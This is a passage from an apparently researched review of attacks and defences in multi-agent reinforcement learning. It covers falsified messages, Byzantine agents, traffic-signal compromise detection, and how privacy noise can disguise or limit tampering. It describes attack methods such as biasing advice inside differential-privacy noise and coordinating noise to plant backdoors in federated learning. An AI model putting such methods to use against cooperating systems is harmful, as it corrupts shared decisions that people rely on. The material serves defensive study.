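| Filter of Xue and colleagues | 81% / 33% | 85% / 40% | 91% / 47% | 88% / 38% |
| AME | 82% / 38% | 88% / 42% | 92% / 51% | 89% / 41% |
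| DMAC | 84% / 60% | 90% / 63% | 94% / 70% | 91% / 66% |

DMAC has a clear lead in every column and loses no performance in normal conditions. It trained only on missing messages, so its protection carried over to a different kind of attack when it received false ones.

AME's small gains are hard to reconcile with the results of Sun and colleagues, whose agents hardly lost any reward. The description of the attacks omits the number of false messages per receiver, which may have exceeded AME's limit. T2MAC agents also choose whom to message, so some may have received too few messages for a useful vote. The learned attacker may also have been weak. At the junction, random messages cut the undefended team's success to 44%, a slightly larger drop than the learned attack caused. An attack like that of Standen and colleagues, which finds the most influential messages at each step, would be a harder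 test for DMAC.

### Training against many different attackers

A team that trains against one attacker may learn to beat only that one. In *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) therefore train the team against a population of attackers. A team of ten has 90 one-way channels, too many for a single attacking network to learn to control well. Their method, MA3C, divides each attack among as many attacking agents as the team has members. Each attacking agent alters one sender's messages, and they learn together to lower the team's reward.

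An evolutionary procedure then generates more groups of attackers, selecting for both harm and variety. Without selection for variety, the population could become many copies of the same attacker. The team and the attackers take turns learning. ℜ-MACRL also collects attackers, but it does not explicitly reward variety, and it trains a filter around the team rather than the team itself.

Yuan and colleagues report that MA3C matched or beat other methods in tests that included StarCraft and the junction. MA3C assumes that attackers can alter every channel, but only by a limited amount, because the researchers consider robustness to unlimited changes on every channel almost impossible. AME instead assumes that the attacker can write anything but reaches fewer than half of the messages. A compromised car that invents its position fits AME's assumption better, while slight interference with every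 radio link fits MA3C's.

### Comparing copies and excluding suspects

Agents that exchange updates while they learn can also obtain several copies of the same message. Many older methods discard the highest and lowest values an agent receives and average the rest. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a false value inside the accepted range still shifts the average. If four honest neighbours send 4, 5, 6 and 7 and a dishonest one sends 7, dropping the two extremes leaves an average of 6, while the honest values average 5.5. The same shift can recur at every update.

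In the paper's method, each agent also relays what its neighbours sent, so one update arrives by several routes and the receiver can compare the copies. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) uses the same idea and proves that all agents still learn the optimal action values if the network has enough of the right connections. It also gives an efficient way to check this condition.

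These methods protect against tampering on the links between agents, but they don't stop a sender from transmitting false information. If a compromised car reports a false position, every relayed copy repeats it. Redundancy helps against such false reports only if the copies come from separate observations. Message authentication already detects changes made in transit, so extra copies of the same message mainly help when a genuine message would otherwise be lost or when agents have no shared keys.

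A team could instead try to identify compromised members and cut them off. Murimi tested this on simulated traffic signals, using a detector that flags agents whose behaviour and communication patterns differ from the rest. Some of the compromised signals acted on corrupted observations, and others followed a fixed or coordinated pattern regardless of traffic. In the best case, with ten of 100 signals compromised, about eight of the ten agents the detector flagged were compromised.

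Results elsewhere were much weaker. Averaged over all attacks, the best version of the detector rated a compromised agent as more suspicious than an honest one 73% of the time with 100 signals and 58% with 25, where guessing would give 50%. With 25 signals, it did slightly worse than a simple check of message consistency on the three attacks where Murimi tried both. The detector was also given the share of compromised agents in advance, and the attackers did not try to avoid it.

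Excluding traffic signals suspected of sending false messages didn't reliably improve traffic, and in one test it made traffic significantly worse. If the team mistakenly excludes a signal that is sending accurate messages, it may lose the only one that can detect a queue building up.

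## Do privacy protections make tampering easier or harder to stop?

Privacy protections can make tampering easier or harder to stop, depending mostly on who adds the noise. If a trusted system adds noise after combining everyone's data, the noise limits how much one false record can change the result. If each agent adds its own noise, as in DPMAC, a compromised agent can hide false data in the noise or add none. Most of the evidence comes from agents that learn with simple tables or from federated learning, and very little comes from teams of deep reinforcement learning agents.

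### How noise hides a lie

Suppose cars add noise with standard deviation σ to the positions they send, and a compromised car also adds a constant bias $b$. The average of $n$ messages has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the bias stands out by three standard errors once

$$n \ge \left(\frac{3\sigma}{b}\right)^2$$

Detecting a bias of half a standard deviation takes 36 messages. If the team halves its privacy budget and the noise doubles, detecting the same bias takes 144. The receiver also needs to know the correct average, which is difficult when the car is moving.

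A receiver that can average out the noise to detect a false report can also use the same method to locate an honest car. Differential privacy quantifies this conflict. Suppose a compromised agent falsifies its private value and then adds the noise correctly. With δ = 0, no message becomes more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely as it would be with the true value. So at ε = 1, a detector that flags 1% of honest messages flags at most 2.7% of these false ones, whatever test it uses.

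An attacker that skips the noise can do more harm. In randomised response, the receiver scales up the bits it gets to correct for the coin flips. An agent whose true bit is 0 but who always sends 1 therefore raises the estimated total by an average of

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

An agent that falsified its bit but still flipped the coins would raise the total by only 1. If it skipped the coin flips, the formula gives an increase of 1.6 at ε = 1 and 10.5 at ε = 0.1. With strong privacy, one agent that skips them can therefore raise the total about as much as ten that lie but still flip the coins.

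Noise also weakens voting over messages. If two of eight teammates lie about whether a crossing is clear, the honest ones win 6–2. If the honest ones use randomised response at ε = 1, the correct answer wins outright only 49% of the time and ties 31% of the time. More honest reports would help, but each one discloses more. Three separate reports about the same cyclist at ε = 1 add up to a privacy budget of 3. An observer who starts at even odds could then become up to 95% certain of a private fact, compared with 73% after one report.

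### An attack built around the noise

Hossain and La (2023), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, designed an attack of this kind for agents that search a grid for a goal. The agents don't use neural networks. Each keeps a table with a value for every action in every situation, and they help one another as follows:

1. An agent asks its neighbours for their action values in its current situation.
2. Each neighbour adds random noise to its values, redraws any result outside the range of possible rewards, and sends them.
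3. A detector flags values that are too far from a historical standard. Because honest noise would set off false alarms, the team has to widen the detector's limits.
4. The agent averages the advice and mixes it with its own values, giving the advice a weight of 10%.

A compromised adviser replaces the normal privacy noise with noise biased towards a harmful action, and adjusts the size of the bias for each request. The table shows results for ten agents on a 10-by-10 grid with ε = 1, averaged over ten runs.

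| Compromised agents | Steps to goal after 5,000 episodes | Episodes to reach the best reward | Episodes until the values settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 2,500 | 2,360 |
| 20% | 11.3 | 3,500 | 2,800 |
| 40% | 12.4 | 4,000 | 3,280 |

False advice clearly slowed the team, but Hossain and La didn't attack a team without noise, so their results don't show that privacy noise was to blame. Their evidence that the attack escapes detection comes from a separate test on 100 random numbers, in which the detector flagged about as many values with the attack as without it.

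The false values are also further from the honest ones than the title suggests. By the paper's formula, even the mildest setting shifts the average by about 1.7 standard deviations of the honest noise. A receiver that knew the right average could detect this from four messages, but the detector checks values one at a time. The paper lists detection thresholds of 100 and 100,000, while the shared values are between −1.5 and 10, so a detector with those settings would never raise an alarm.

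### False pieces in a secret sum

Secret sharing can hide tampering without any noise. In the earlier example, three cars held the values 7, 12 and −4, and the team error was 5. If car B adds 10 to the piece it sends to car A, the error becomes 15. Every car's gradient is proportional to this error, so all three gradients triple. If car B subtracts 10 instead, the error becomes −5, and all three networks update in the wrong direction.

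Because the pieces look random, nobody can tell which one is false. The last car to broadcast its column sum has even more power, because it has already received the other sums and can choose its own to produce any total.

PE-VDN, the method of Gohari and colleagues, adds privacy noise through DP-SGD, which also happens to limit some of the damage a false total can do. DP-SGD clips gradients, so a false total can reverse an update but can't make it arbitrarily large.

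### Why a private mechanism can resist false data

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the outcome, even if an attacker has removed or falsified it. At ε = 1, if a system would choose a dangerous route 1% of the time, one false record can raise this to at most 2.7%, and three can raise it to at most 20%. With five false records, the guarantee no longer sets any limit.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *More Than Privacy*, describe how agents can use this property to choose advisers. Each neighbour $j$ gets a score $q_j$ based on its past rewards, and the agent picks an adviser at random with probability

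$$P(j) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\, q_j}{2\Delta}\right)$$

where Δ is the most that one record can change a score. This rule is called the exponential mechanism. Suppose two good advisers each score 1, a malicious one scores 0, and Δ is 1.

| Privacy budget | Chance of picking the malicious adviser | Chance if it fakes a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 23% | 33% |
| ε = 10 | 0.3% | 33% |

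With strong privacy, noise keeps the agent from making much use of any score, true or fake. The agent therefore picks the malicious adviser almost as often as the others even when its score is honest, so the adviser gains little by faking it. With weak privacy, the agent nearly always avoids a bad adviser with an honest record, but the adviser can easily fool it with a fake one.

Zhu and colleagues report that, when malicious agents were present, agents using a method of this type earned more total reward and learned faster than agents that asked every neighbour for advice. They also communicated less, because they stopped asking for advice when the privacy budget ran out. However, the method does not identify the malicious agents. *New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes what seems to be the same method, tested on routing data packets through a network.

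The guarantee covers only the records that go into the random choice. The mechanism does not limit what a malicious adviser says once an agent has picked it. It also does not limit an attacker who writes the noisy message directly, because that attacker chooses the output instead of the input.

### Combining noise with separate defences

*BRNES* (Hossain, La and colleagues) uses different tools for privacy and tampering. Its agents also learn with tables on a grid. To limit false advice, an agent asks only agents within a zone around it, and all agents start each episode in random places, so the same attacker rarely stays near the same victim. The agent then averages the advice and gives it a weight of 15%.

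To protect privacy, an adviser randomly replaces some of its four action values with others from the same set. The table shows learning time in seconds for ten agents on a 10-by-10 grid. AdhocTD uses no privacy noise, while DA-RL uses differential privacy to improve learning but has no zones or weighting.

| Malicious advisers | AdhocTD | DA-RL | BRNES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 750 | 1,033 | 1,189 |
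| 30% | 14,846 | 2,470 | 1,598 |
| 40% | 15,640 | 2,660 | 1,878 |

When 40% of advisers were malicious, BRNES took 58% longer than with none, while AdhocTD took 21 times as long. In a separate test, a curious agent tried to infer an adviser's movements by repeatedly asking for advice. It succeeded more than 70% of the time when advisers added no noise and much less often when they did, but stronger privacy slowed learning.

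The resistance to false advice probably comes from the zones and the weighting rather than the noise. Hossain and colleagues didn't test BRNES under attack with the noise switched off, but at ε = 1 the noise leaves little in the advice that could help or harm. Each action keeps its true value with probability 30%, compared with 25% if the adviser picked one of the four at random.

The privacy guarantee is also narrower than the paper's proof suggests. Every replacement is another real value from the adviser's table, so the receiver is unsure only which action a value belongs to. A receiver that gets the value 3.7, for example, knows that the adviser's table contains 3.7.

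The weighting limits the effect of a single piece of advice but not of a long series. For an action the agent never tries itself, ten rounds of advice reduce the weight of the agent's original estimate to about 20% ($0.85^{10}$). The malicious advisers in these tests also didn't disguise their lies as privacy noise. Hossain and La's attack used that disguise and succeeded against a very similar system with a different kind of noise.

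### What happens with neural networks

The best evidence on neural networks comes from federated learning, though it doesn't cover teams that act together. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers who add the required privacy noise plant weaker backdoors, but the noise also hides their updates from defences that look for unusual ones. If they skip the noise, their backdoors are strong but they are easier to detect. These results only partly support earlier studies, which suggested that privacy noise protects against backdoors by masking the attacker's updates.

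A group of attackers can get both advantages by coordinating their noise. The coordinated attack worked 90.3% of the time on average against six defences on image and text tasks. Every countermeasure tested reduced either accuracy or privacy. *Exploiting Gaussian Noise Variance for Dynamic Differential Poisoning in Federated Learning* (Hossain, Badsha and colleagues, 2025) identifies a similar weakness.

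Attackers can also turn tampering into a privacy attack. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) points out that malicious participants who obtain honest participants' random seeds can recompute the noise those seeds generated and subtract it.

The closest test with deep multi-agent reinforcement learning is small. In *Adaptive Privacy‑Preserving Hierarchical Coordination for Multi‑Robot Systems*, Fatima (2026) trained five simulated robots with PPO to complete ten tasks on a grid. The robots add noise to the information they use to coordinate, either at a fixed level or at a level that changes with deadlines and crowding. In the attack, up to two robots act at random and falsify the data that the others use to form groups. The table shows how often the team finished every task.

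| Noise | No attack | Attack | Attack, with the highest and lowest values dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 79.5% | 71.7% | 72.0% |
| Adaptive | 79.7% | 75.9% | 76.4% |

Adaptive noise may help, but with ten runs each, the 4-point gap under attack could be chance. Dropping extreme values made almost no difference, perhaps because it removes only one value at each end and there can be two attackers. Fatima didn't attack a team without noise, so the test can't show whether noise made the attack more or less effective. The privacy budget was 48.4 per step, which guarantees almost no privacy, yet in the main tests this much noise cut the completion rate from 97.6% to 72.9%, doing about three times as much damage as the attack.

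### Can one remedy serve both aims?

Agents can make false reports harder to hide by sharing averages instead of single readings, because averages need less noise to protect privacy. *Private and Byzantine-Proof Cooperative Decision-Making* (Dubey and Pentland, 2020) studies agents that repeatedly choose among the same options and tell each other the average reward of each. One reward hardly changes an average of many, so the noise can shrink as rewards accumulate. With one of the permitted settings, the noise scale falls from 0.16 after 100 rewards to 0.025 after 10,000, while the privacy of any single reward improves.

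Less noise should make a false average easier to detect, but Dubey and Pentland didn't test this because they use separate algorithms for privacy and for malicious agents. The approach also needs a quantity that stays the same, such as the average reward of an option, rather than one that changes, such as a moving car's position.

Agents can use cryptography to check hidden numbers without revealing them. In verifiable secret sharing, each agent publishes a commitment to every piece, which is a code that fixes the number without disclosing it. With suitable codes, anyone can combine the commitments for one column and check them against the sum that the car broadcasts. This would catch a car that waits for the other sums and then makes up its own, but not car B, which can commit to the false piece from the start.

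A range proof would limit how much car B could lie. It is a type of zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a hidden number meets a condition without revealing the number. If the cars had to prove that their values lie between −20 and 20, car B could no longer report 1,000, but it could still report −20 instead of 12.

Agents could also prove that they drew their noise correctly. *Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation* (2025) develops such a check for the rule used to pick advisers. In the randomised response example, verified noise would cut a liar's effect at ε = 0.1 from that of 10.5 agents to that of one.

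None of these proofs shows that a number is true. A car, for example, can report a false position and still prove that the position is on the map. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) makes this point about language-model agents, whose proofs cover the value an agent committed to but not whether it matches the original record. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise notes that a malicious result still gets a valid proof if it follows the agreed rules.

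There seems to be no published test of verifiable secret sharing or range proofs in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning. Even in ordinary decentralised machine learning, *ImprovDML* (2025) finds few methods that combine privacy with resistance to malicious agents. These techniques could also add considerable overhead. With three agents, PE-VDN would need 14,400 commitments and 4,800 range proofs for each batch of 32 episodes with 50 steps each. That may be practical in training, where a delay only slows learning, but a car at a junction would have to check each proof before it could safely act on the message.
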